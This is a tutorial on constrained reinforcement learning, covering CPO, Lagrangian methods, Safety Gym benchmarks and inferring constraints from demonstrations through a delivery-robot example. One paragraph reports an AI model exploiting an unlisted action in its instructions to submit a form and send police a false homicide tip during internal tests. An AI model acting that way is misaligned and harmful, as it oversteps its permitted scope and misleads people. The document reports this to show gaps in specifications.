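# Learning constraints for constrained policy optimisation: teaching an agent what it should not do

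## What it means to give an agent a constraint

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping one or more costs within fixed limits. The reward measures how well the agent does its task, and the costs measure harm, such as collisions, broken equipment or dangerous advice. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the best-known algorithm in the field, trains an agent in small steps that approximately respect the limits throughout training, but somebody has to supply the costs and limits before training starts. Often nobody has written them down, so people have to work out the constraint from a record of how careful humans did the job, or from human judgements about which outcomes were harmful. Most methods for doing this come from control and robotics. Developers of language models face a version of the same problem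 when they train a network on human judgements to predict how harmful a reply is.

### A robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer. A short route through a work area is worth 10, a long route around the work area is worth 9, and a third route is worth 4. The people who guide the robot never take it through the work area. They use the long route instead and have left no explanation.

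This small example has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. A *state* describes the agent's situation, which here includes the robot's position and sensor readings. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as picking one of the three routes at the depot. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy can give the long route a probability of 1, or give it 0.99 and the short route 0.01. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. The states, actions and reward function, together with the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving from one state to the next, form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

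The agent's objective is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over randomness in the policy's choices and in the world. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. The robot makes its one decision at the first step, so discounting does not change its three values. An agent given only the reward takes the short route on every delivery.

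### Costs and limits

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second set of numbers. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard definition, which they credit to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. Next to the reward function stand one or more cost functions, each of which assigns a cost to what happens at a step, and each cost function has a limit d. The expected total cost of a policy has the same form as its expected total reward:

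J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

A *constraint* is a cost function together with its limit d, which some papers call a threshold or a budget. A policy is feasible if it satisfies J_C(π) ≤ d for every constraint, and the agent's problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest J(π). The same cost function makes a very different rule with a limit of 0 than with a limit of 5.

In the robot example, entering the work area has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0. This makes the short route infeasible. The other two routes are feasible, and the long one is better, with a value of 9 against 4. Raising the short route's value from 10 to 10,000 would not change this result, whereas a large enough gain can outweigh a fixed penalty.

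Reward and cost are both sums over the states and actions that a policy passes through, so both depend only on how often the policy visits each of them. The *occupancy measure* records this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where P is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1 over an endless run. To get the expected total cost back, multiply each ρ(s, a) by the cost of that state and action, add up the products and divide by 1 − γ.

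That last division is easy to overlook because Liu and colleagues use the same symbol for the limit on the discounted total and the limit on the average under ρ. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.01 on the total corresponds to a limit of 0.0001 on the average, so copying a limit from one formula into the other without rescaling it loosens or tightens the constraint a hundredfold.

The occupancy measure is useful because expected reward and expected cost are both linear in it. Finding the best feasible policy is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve routinely, when the problem is finite and its transition probabilities are known. Altman's earlier paper, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, extends the theory to countably many states and actions. It also shows that an optimal policy need depend only on the present state, not the history.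 Large or continuous problems, such as controlling a robot with cameras and many joints, need other methods, including CPO.

The occupancy measure also limits what we can learn about a constraint by watching an expert. Two policies with the same ρ have the same expected total cost under every cost function of this kind, so the expert's behaviour can reveal the constraint only through where the expert goes and how often. For the people who guide the robot, ρ is zero everywhere inside the work area and along the third route.

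### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint forbids any cost on any run. A soft constraint bounds the expected total, so some runs may exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough below it. In a CMDP, the limit determines whether a constraint is hard or soft. If costs are never negative and the limit is 0, the average over runs can meet the limit only if practically every run has zero cost. Any limit above 0 allows some runs to incur a cost. More generally, Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard when its limit equals the lowest total cost that any run can achieve, which most work takes to be 0.

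A small limit on expected cost can be less strict than it sounds. Suppose that crossing the work area counts as a disaster with a cost of 1, and that the designers set the limit at 0.01. The expected cost of a policy is then the probability that it crosses, so the limit permits a disaster in one run out of a hundred. The best policy under this limit takes the short route on 1% of deliveries and the long route on the rest, for an expected reward of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.01, compared with 9 for the long route alone. A robot that makes a thousand deliveries a day would cross the work area about ten times a day to gain a tenth of one percent in reward, and the training algorithm would have done what the designers asked. The constraint allows this because one disaster in a hundred runs has the same expected cost as a scratch worth 0.01 on every run.

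Discounting loosens the limit further. If the disaster comes at step 100 and γ is 0.99, its cost of 1 is discounted to 0.37, so the same limit of 0.01 permits it in 2.7% of runs. Designers can avoid this by adding up undiscounted costs over runs of a fixed maximum length, as *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) does in its experiments.

The same paper lists other kinds of constraint that researchers have used, and some of them deal with rare disasters better:

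- A *chance constraint* bounds the probability that the total cost of a run reaches some level. When the only possible costs are 0 and 1, this is the expected-cost limit over again. It differs once costs vary in size, because small scratches no longer use up the allowance for disasters.
- A constraint on *conditional value at risk* bounds the average cost over the worst fraction of runs. If the designers look at the worst 1% of deliveries, the policy that crosses once in a hundred has an average cost of 1 there, and any limit below 1 rules it out.
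- A *per-state constraint* bounds the expected cost of the next action separately in every state, so that good behaviour in one place cannot pay for bad behaviour in another. Small permitted risks can still add up over a long run.

People accept soft constraints even when lives are at stake because chance affects whether harm occurs. If a worker may step out from behind a van on the long route too, every route carries some probability of a collision, and a limit of 0 on collisions leaves the robot with no feasible policy except, perhaps, staying in the depot. A designer can set a hard limit on what the robot controls, such as entering the work area. For outcomes that depend partly on luck, usually only a positive limit can be met by any policy, and someone has to justify the value chosen.

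### Why safety should stand apart from the task

Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that safety requirements should be separate from the task specification, and that constraints are the natural way to express them. On this view, a designer should give harm its own function instead of subtracting it from the reward. They pointed to engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm.

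One argument against using a single reward is that the designer has to decide how much task performance one unit of harm is worth, and can't check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. A human also has to choose the limit in a constraint, but that limit is expressed in units of the harm itself, such as one crossing in a hundred deliveries. People can debate whether that limit is tolerable and count crossings to check whether a policy complies.

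A fixed rate of exchange also concerns only the final policy, while a robot that learns in the real world can hurt someone early in training. Ray and colleagues wanted the limits to hold throughout training, but acknowledged that the CMDP does not ensure this by itself. It defines which policies are acceptable, but how an agent can stay among them while learning depends on the algorithm.

They also pointed out that there is usually a level at which a system is safe enough, and reducing the cost below that level brings no meaningful benefit. A constraint's limit marks that level. If harm is instead subtracted from the reward, no level is marked, and the agent keeps giving up task performance to reduce the cost even when the system is already safe enough.

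Ray and colleagues also considered defining an agent as safe if it can undo everything it does. They rejected this definition because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot held to it would have trouble handing a parcel to a customer.

The best-known objection to constraints is that they only move the difficulty from designing a reward function to designing a cost function. A reward function that looks correct can produce behaviour nobody wanted, and so can a cost function. Ray and colleagues answered that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn cost functions just as well. They also conjectured that separating what an agent should not do from what it should do would make the prohibitions easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward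 for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

The conjecture is plausible, and it is a large part of the motivation for learning constraints. The experiments did not test it, since the simulator supplied every cost function. The answer also implies that separating safety from the task helps only to the extent that the cost function is right.

### Why the cost function is hard to write

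A simple constraint, such as a cost of 1 for entering the work area, may not cover every case the robot meets. The work area may move from week to week or stand empty at night, and perhaps the guides would allow the robot to cross the edge of the area to avoid a child. A person standing there would know what to do in each case but might struggle to list the cases in advance.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a highway. The distance it should keep from other cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. A small gap is fine in slow, dense traffic on a clear day, but fast, sparse traffic in bad weather calls for a much larger one. No single distance is right for all conditions, and experienced drivers follow the rule without being able to state it as a formula.

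The other difficulty is that a designer can leave something out of the cost function. In Safety Gym, a benchmark built by Ray and colleagues, simulated robots move through cluttered spaces, and by default the cost is 1 for an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. In one set of environments, a robot must reach a goal while avoiding marked danger zones, and there is also a fragile vase that it can hit at no cost. This is deliberate, but a designer who had forgotten about vases would have written the same cost function, and an agent trained on it would have no reason to avoid them.

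Written instructions to current AI agents have gaps of the same kind. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions that barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms, and it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. This was one of the incidents behind Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

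### The order of the work

Suppose nobody can write the robot's cost function, and the designers have only the guides to learn from. They first choose whether to infer a constraint or a reward that already includes the guides' caution. Next they collect data, which may be recorded routes or people's verdicts on routes the robot proposes. From the data they infer a cost function and a limit, taking care not to forbid the third route merely because the guides never use it. Then they train a policy under the inferred constraint. Because the learned cost will not match the true cost exactly, they need a bound on how much true cost a policy can incur while staying within the learned limit. Before the robot leaves the depot, they test the learned constraint on situations the guides never demonstrated.

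## How Constrained Policy Optimization enforces a constraint it is given

Suppose the delivery robot's designers have a cost function and a limit, which they either wrote down or inferred from the guides. They still need an algorithm that finds a good policy within the limit and, if the robot learns on real streets, keeps it within the limit during training. Achiam and colleagues designed CPO for this case. Before each small policy change, CPO uses recent experience to estimate how the change will affect the reward and the cost.

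### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

At each update, the robot has a current policy π and a batch of runs recorded under it. Ideally, it would switch to the policy with the highest reward among those that are close to π and have a cost within the limit. But measuring a candidate policy's cost directly requires running it, and a bad candidate could hurt someone, so CPO predicts the cost from the recorded runs.

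The prediction uses *advantages*. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then goes back to following π, compared with following π from s onwards. An exact identity links these advantages to the difference in total cost between a new policy π′ and the current one:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

This average is over the states π′ visits and the actions it takes. Those states can't be known in advance, so CPO uses the states in the recorded batch, which π visited. It weights each recorded action by how much more or less likely π′ is than π to choose it. The result is the *surrogate cost*. The same calculation for reward gives the *surrogate objective*.

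The substitution misses the combined effect of changing more than one choice. Suppose the robot reaches the work area only if it turns left at one crossing and then goes straight on at the next. The current policy does each with probability 0.1, so the robot enters the work area in 1% of runs. A new policy does each with probability 0.2, so the robot enters in 4% of runs. Leaving discounting aside, the surrogate predicts 3%. It adds one percentage point for changing the first choice alone and one for changing the second alone, but misses the additional point from changing both, because in the recorded batch the robot still reaches the second crossing at the old rate. This error is negligible for small changes. If each probability rises only to 0.11, the surrogate predicts 1.2% and the true figure is 1.21%.

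### Keeping the new policy close to the old one

CPO therefore limits how far the policy can move in one update. It measures the distance by the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions. In a state s it is

KL(π′ ‖ π)[s] = Σₐ π′(a|s) · log( π′(a|s) / π(a|s) )

This is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and large when π′ often picks actions that π rarely picked. CPO averages it over the states in the batch and requires the average to be at most a step size δ. The policies that meet this condition form the *trust region*.

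With δ = 0.01, a policy that takes each of two routes half the time can shift to taking one of them about 57% of the time, and a policy that takes the short route 1% of the time can shift to about 2.7%. The second shift changes the distribution only slightly, but it nearly triples the risk of crossing the work area. The trust region keeps the surrogates accurate enough for the cost constraint to work, but it does not keep the robot safe by itself.

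The whole update is then:

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π′ ‖ π) ≤ δ

Here A is the reward advantage, and both averages take states from the old policy and actions from the new one.

Achiam and colleagues first derived a stricter update that, in theory, never lowers the reward or breaks the constraint. It adds a safety margin to the predicted cost instead of using a trust region, and the margin grows with the square root of the KL divergence. When γ is close to 1, the margin is so large that the policy barely changes, so they replaced the margin with the trust region and accepted a weaker guarantee.

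### Solving for the step

The policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters, and solving the update exactly would take too long. Since the step is small, CPO replaces the curved functions with simple approximations around the current parameters. Let x be the change in the parameters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update in this simplified form:

maximise gᵀx

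subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, which point in the directions in which each rises fastest. The number c is J_C(π) − d, the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds its limit, so it is negative when the cost is below the limit. The matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The approximation is linear for reward and cost but quadratic for the KL divergence, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy.

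This problem has thousands of unknowns but very few constraints, which makes it easier to solve through its *dual*. The dual has one unknown per constraint: λ for the trust region and ν for the cost. Once CPO has found them, the step follows:

x = (1/λ) · H⁻¹(g − νb)

CPO moves in the direction that raises reward minus ν times cost. The multiplier ν is a penalty coefficient, and CPO calculates the value that keeps the predicted cost within the limit, so nobody has to choose it. With a single cost, a formula gives both unknowns. Inverting H directly would take too much computation, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b.

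If the current cost is so far below the limit that no step in the trust region could reach it, CPO ignores the cost and improves the reward. If the limit cuts through the trust region, CPO takes the step that improves the reward most while keeping the cost within the limit. If the cost is so far above the limit that no step in the trust region could bring it within the limit, the problem has no solution.

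The approximations can be wrong even when a solution exists, so CPO checks the proposed step before accepting it. It computes the surrogate cost and the KL divergence at the new parameters without the linear and quadratic approximations. If either is too high, it shortens the step and checks again. This *backtracking line search* uses the same batch of runs as the rest of the update, so it catches errors from the approximations but not from an unrepresentative batch.

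### Recovery and cost shaping

When no step in the trust region satisfies the constraint, CPO forgets about reward for one update and moves to the edge of the region in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

x = −√( 2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) · H⁻¹b

A line search follows here too. The robot may need several such updates to get back within its limit, and it exceeds that limit until then.

To make this rarer, Achiam and colleagues used what they call *cost shaping*, which adds a safety margin by replacing the cost C with C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ is never negative. In their experiments, C was 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and Δ was based on the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the task). A small neural network, retrained at every update, predicted this probability. The robot then incurs some cost for approaching the work area as well as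 for entering it. This also gives the algorithm more to learn from, because the robot incurs a cost before any harm occurs.

The original CPO experiments already trained agents on a partly learned cost. This cost was unusually safe because the learned part could only add to a cost the designers had written, whereas a cost function learned entirely from data can also be too low.

### What the guarantee is worth

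Achiam and colleagues proved two bounds for the exact version of the update. Proposition 1 limits how much reward a single update can lose. Proposition 2 does the same for safety:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. It measures how much those actions could change the expected cost in the worst state. The bound in Proposition 1 has the same form, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages.

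The bound has (1 − γ)² in its denominator. One factor of 1 − γ comes from turning an average per step into a total over a run. The other comes from using the old policy's states in place of the new policy's, because a changed action can alter every later state, and roughly 1/(1 − γ) later steps matter.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the new policy can exceed its limit by at most about 1.3 at γ = 0.9 and about 140 at γ = 0.99. If costs are at most 1 per step, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 can't exceed 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. Lowering the bound on the excess to 1 at γ = 0.99, with the same ε, would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. The 2017 experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 560 for the same ε. The limits in those experiments were between 0.1 and 10.

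The proof also assumes exact averages, while CPO estimates them from a batch of runs. The bound covers only updates where the constrained problem has a solution, so it does not apply to recovery steps. The propositions are a good argument for taking small steps, but only experiments can show whether CPO keeps a robot near its limit.

### Adjusting the multiplier by trial and error

The main alternative to CPO is the Lagrangian method, also called primal-dual optimisation. It subtracts the excess cost, multiplied by ν, from the reward:

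J(π) − ν · ( J_C(π) − d )

The policy improves on this combined score by ordinary reinforcement learning. After each update, the algorithm raises ν if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below, but never below zero:

ν ← max( 0, ν + α · ( J_C(π) − d ) )

CPO calculates ν from scratch at every update. A Lagrangian method instead carries ν over from one update to the next and corrects it gradually, at a speed set by the learning rate α.

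The delivery robot shows why this can be dangerous during training. Suppose its limit is 0.01 crossings per delivery and its policy adapts at once to each new value of ν. The short route is worth 1 more than the long one, so the robot keeps crossing until ν passes 1. If ν starts at 0 and α is 0.01, the robot crosses the work area on every delivery for the first 102 updates. It then stops crossing, and ν slowly falls. After 99 updates ν drops below 1, the robot crosses on every delivery for one update, and the cycle repeats. Over each full cycle, the robot crosses on exactly 1% of deliveries, as the limit allows, but it never settles on a policy that crosses 1% of the time. Real policies adapt more gradually, so the swings are smoother, but they have the same cause.

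Starting with a large ν avoids the early constraint violations but makes the robot too cautious. It also doesn't prevent later violations, because the right value of ν can jump when the agent discovers a new behaviour that yields more reward.

### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, an agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and has to avoid bombs. They trained a point mass, a four-legged robot called Ant and a simple humanoid on Circle, but only the point mass and Ant on Gather. They used 5 random seeds in the point-mass environments and 10 in the others. In the point-mass version of Gather, the limit was 0.1, or about one bomb in every ten runs.

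"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region and line search, so the two differed mainly in how they found ν. CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit in the simpler environments and close to it in the rest, without giving up reward. The Lagrangian method usually ended up within the limit but often strayed from it during training. With the Ant on the Circle task, it stayed roughly within the limit until around update 350, when the Ant learned to run and the cost rose too quickly for the updates to ν to compensate. Starting ν at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits but could greatly reduce its reward.

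The experiments also included fixed penalties, which were very sensitive to the coefficient. On Ant-Circle, a coefficient of 1 had almost no effect, and the agent pursued reward at a very high cost. With a coefficient of 5, the agent avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. A designer would have had to train the agent repeatedly to find a workable value between 1 and 5.

In every environment except the point-mass Gather, the main comparison measured the shaped cost C⁺, since that was what the algorithms constrained. The original cost is never higher than C⁺, so an agent that keeps C⁺ within the limit also keeps the original cost within it. In a separate comparison on the original cost, shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, though CPO came close to the limit even without shaping. In the more complex environments, the authors also had to make the estimator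 of cost advantages discount later steps more heavily. Without this change, the estimator greatly exaggerated the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps.

### Safety Gym reversed the ranking

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Joshua Achiam, who was first author on the CPO paper, tested CPO on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym. They compared it with Lagrangian versions of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the standard algorithm that CPO extends, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler related algorithm that is also standard. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps. The table gives averages over all 18 environments and three seeds, scaled so that PPO trained without any constraint scores 1.

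| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO ended up with more than half the excess cost of an unconstrained agent. The Lagrangian agents removed nearly all of the excess and also did less harm over the whole of training, although limiting harm during training was supposed to be CPO's strength. Ray and colleagues wrote that this contradicted the 2017 result, and they attributed the discrepancy to approximation errors in CPO on harder environments.

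Unlike the earlier comparison, this one used CPO without cost shaping, and the researchers warned that their hand-tuned settings might not show any of the algorithms at its best. The Lagrangian agents' low costs also sometimes make them look better than they were. With the four-legged robot Doggo, the two Lagrangian methods earned 0% and 5% of the unconstrained reward, so they stayed safe mostly by not doing the task. CPO earned 55%, but its excess cost was slightly higher than that of unconstrained PPO.

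TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same kind of trust region as CPO, so CPO's problem probably lies in how it handles the cost. A likely explanation is that CPO doesn't keep track of past overshoots. If the surrogate cost is always a little too low, every CPO update aims for the limit and ends above it. In a Lagrangian method, each overshoot adds to ν, which keeps rising until the measured cost comes down, whatever caused the error.

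### Why CPO overshoots, and what people have tried

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, give two reasons why CPO swings above and below its limit. Its estimates of cost advantages are noisy, and the constraint affects the update only once the policy is close to the limit. CPO can therefore approach the limit without slowing down, then rely on noisy estimates to avoid crossing it.

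Their own algorithm, C-TRPO, measures the distance between policies by adding a term to the KL divergence. This term grows without bound as a policy's cost approaches the limit, so the trust region can contain only safe policies. The steps then tend to run alongside the limit instead of into it. If the algorithm could compute this distance exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never break the constraint. In practice it estimates the distance, so it can still break the constraint and need a recovery step.

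Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) addressed CPO's slow recovery in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm first takes the best step for reward, ignoring the cost. If the resulting policy breaks the constraint, the algorithm moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint, so the agent can keep improving its reward while it recovers. The worst-case bound is the same as in Proposition 2 for a policy that starts within its limit, and gets looser with the size of the violation for one that starts outside. On four tasks, with five runs each, Yang and colleagues reported about 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and around 15% more reward.

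Researchers have also tried to improve Lagrangian methods. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the usual rule for ν is what control engineers call integral control, because it responds to the sum of past errors. They added terms for the current error and for how fast the cost is changing, which damps the swings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, say that oscillations and frequent violations persist even with this change. They use active disturbance rejection control, a different control technique, and claim up to 74% fewer violations.

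*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds an extra penalty that applies only while the cost is above the limit. The penalty is weaker when the cost is more sensitive to the policy's parameters, because a strong correction would then overshoot. The extra penalty lets the policy start moving back towards the limit before ν has adjusted.

### How the methods compare now

Recent comparisons disagree about which method is best. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems from operations research, TRPO-Lagrangian best balanced reward and violations overall, and CPO was among the most stable methods. As in Safety Gym, a trust region combined with a multiplier that carries over from one update to the next did better than CPO's exact calculation.

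Both methods did worse in the experiments in *SteinGate* (2026). On tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later suite of the same type as Safety Gym, CPO earned high rewards but stayed close to or above its limit and often broke it during training. The Lagrangian agents also stayed above their limits, unlike in Safety Gym. Differences in tuning could explain this, since a Lagrangian method depends heavily on its learning rate for ν. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), Lagrangian methods again oscillated around the limit. The paper's new method did consistently well but did not beat the trust-region methods on every task.

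Most of these numbers come from people who compared their own algorithm with older ones and had more reason to tune their own. *SafeOR-Gym* and Safety Gym are benchmarks with no new algorithm to promote, so their results deserve more weight, and TRPO-Lagrangian outperformed CPO in both. TRPO-Lagrangian is a sensible default for training in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. Neither method is enough on a real robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a Lagrangian policy can break its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

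### Limiting the chance of a bad run

All these methods constrain the average cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead adapts CPO to a chance constraint, which limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some level.

Ordinary CPO can limit how often runs exceed the level if each run is given a cost of 1 when it exceeds the level and 0 otherwise. But when the target is low, the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. With a target of 2%, a batch of 100 runs contains two that exceed the level on average, and about one batch in eight contains none.

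Tangri and Calliess instead use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost, which every run helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance, states that the probability of the total exceeding its mean by t or more is at most σ² / (σ² + t²). The mean must therefore be at least seven standard deviations below the level to guarantee at most a 2% chance of exceeding it. The algorithm adds this condition to CPO's trust-region update. If no step can meet the condition, the algorithm gets as close as it can, first lowering the mean if that is too high.

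They compared it with CPO using the 0-or-1 cost, so the results give little evidence about how CPO performs on ordinary average costs. The target was 2% in three simulated environments: a four-legged robot running on a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot reaching targets among hazards (PointGoal) and an agent crossing a small icy grid (IcyLake). The figures below are averaged over the second half of training and across 30 seeds.

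| Environment | Runs over the level, CPO | Runs over the level, Cantelli | Reward, CPO | Reward, Cantelli | Reward, PPO without constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 3.0% | 0.2% | 203 | 81 | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | 6.0% | 1.1% | 12.1 | 4.0 | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The Cantelli method met the target on average in every environment, but its reward was between a third and two thirds lower than CPO's. A version of CPO that constrains conditional value at risk was competitive with the Cantelli method on PointGoal, with 1.5% of runs over the level and a reward of 6.4.

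The policies typically settled at about six standard deviations on EcoAnt and five on PointGoal, short of the seven. They met the 2% target only because the inequality allows for much worse distributions than the ones that occurred. That caution was still justified. If the costs had followed a bell curve, those distances would have meant a bad run about once in a billion on EcoAnt and once in ten million on PointGoal, but the real rates were 0.2% and 1.1%.

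Under a strict target, the method's estimates also need the share of runs with any cost to be larger than the target, here 2%, to stay stable. Battery use easily meets this condition because every run uses some. Entering the work area may not, because a good policy almost never does it. The estimates of μ and σ would then depend on a handful of runs and become unstable too.

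## Deciding between a learned constraint and a learned reward

Designers who have only a record of the guides' routes can try to infer the cost function and limit that CPO and the Lagrangian methods need. Or they can infer a reward function that includes the guides' caution, and train the robot on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Learning a reward is simpler, and it often leads to the same behaviour while the robot's task stays the same. It can go wrong when the robot gets a new task, or when the guides' rule allows an occasional crossing.

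### What IRL and ICRL infer

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. The guides always take the long route, so any reward function that ranks this route highest fits their behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits too, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns any reward. IRL algorithms therefore need a way to choose among the candidates. A common one is a game between a policy π and a reward function f:

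minimise over π, maximise over f: J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

Here π_E is the expert's policy, and J(π, f) is the expected total of f under π. The algorithm looks for a reward function on which the expert does better than the current policy, improves the policy on that function, and repeats until it can no longer find such a function.

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) usually takes the reward as known and infers only a constraint. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that the constraint should forbid highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not. The guides earned 9 when they could have earned 10 on the short route, so something must be wrong with the short route. They also avoided the third route, but its low reward of 4 is enough to explain that.

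An ICRL algorithm alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and correcting the constraint. In the first round there is no constraint, and the robot takes the short route. The guides never take that route, so the algorithm assigns a cost to the work area. In the second round the robot takes the long route, as the guides do, and the algorithm stops.

Liu and colleagues explain that ICRL assumes a known reward because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. The guides may avoid the work area because someone has forbidden it, or because the short route is worth less to them than the designers think. Assuming the reward is known rules out the second explanation. The assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot, since designers can measure travel times. It is harder to justify for human drivers, who differ in where they want to go and how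 fast they like to get there.

### Why they coincide on a single task

Papers on learned constraints usually write the Lagrangian method's multiplier as λ instead of ν. Collecting the terms of its combined score that depend on the policy gives

J(π, r) − λ · ( J(π, c) − d ) = J(π, r − λc) + λd

The last term is the same for every policy, so once λ reaches its final value, training under the constraint amounts to maximising the ordinary reward r − λc. IRL could have inferred that reward directly.

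In the robot's case, let c be 1 for crossing the work area and let λ be 1.5. The short route is then worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so the robot takes the long route, which is worth 9. It would make the same choice under a constraint that allows no crossings. An observer of this one task could not tell whether its designers had used a penalty or a constraint.

### A new task can make the penalty too small

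Suppose roadworks slow the long route and lower its value to 8. The short route is still worth 8.5 after the penalty, so the robot now crosses the work area on every delivery. Under the constraint, it still takes the long route.

The designers inferred the same cost function in both cases. A learned penalty also keeps the multiplier from the old task, while constrained training finds a new one, which here must be greater than 2. The designers could not have learned from the guides' routes that 1.5 was too low, because turning down a gain of 1 is consistent with any penalty above 1.

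A designer who knows that the rule is absolute could, in theory, set a penalty larger than any gain the robot will ever encounter. But the designer would have to guess the largest gain in advance, and large penalties can stop an agent from learning its task, as they did in the fixed-penalty experiments with CPO.

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested learned rewards and penalties on a simulated car at a four-way intersection. With a reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning, the car usually avoided crashes, since crashing also lowered its reward. But it ignored rules that conflicted with its reward, such as speed limits and keeping its distance. When the researchers applied a learned penalty to a new reward, the car broke the rules much more often. They suspected that the penalty was no longer the right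 size.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) theoretically compared ICRL with a method that learns a correction to a known reward. The correction takes fewer samples to learn, but it may not keep the policy safe in a new environment. Transferring a constraint largely avoids this problem.

A learned constraint, like a learned reward, is not guaranteed to transfer between robots. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint inference identifies the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failure states. These states depend on how the robot moves, so a constraint learned on a robot with good brakes may be wrong for one with bad brakes.

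### When the rule allows some crossings

So far the limit has been 0. Suppose instead that the guides may cross the work area on at most 30% of trips. Their best policy is then to take the short route on 30% of trips and the long route on the rest.

An IRL algorithm needs a reward function under which this mixture is optimal. The function must give both routes the same value, because if one were worth more, always taking it would earn more reward than the mixture. But when the values are equal, always crossing is also optimal, so the robot can maximise the inferred reward and still cross more than three times as often as the rule allows.

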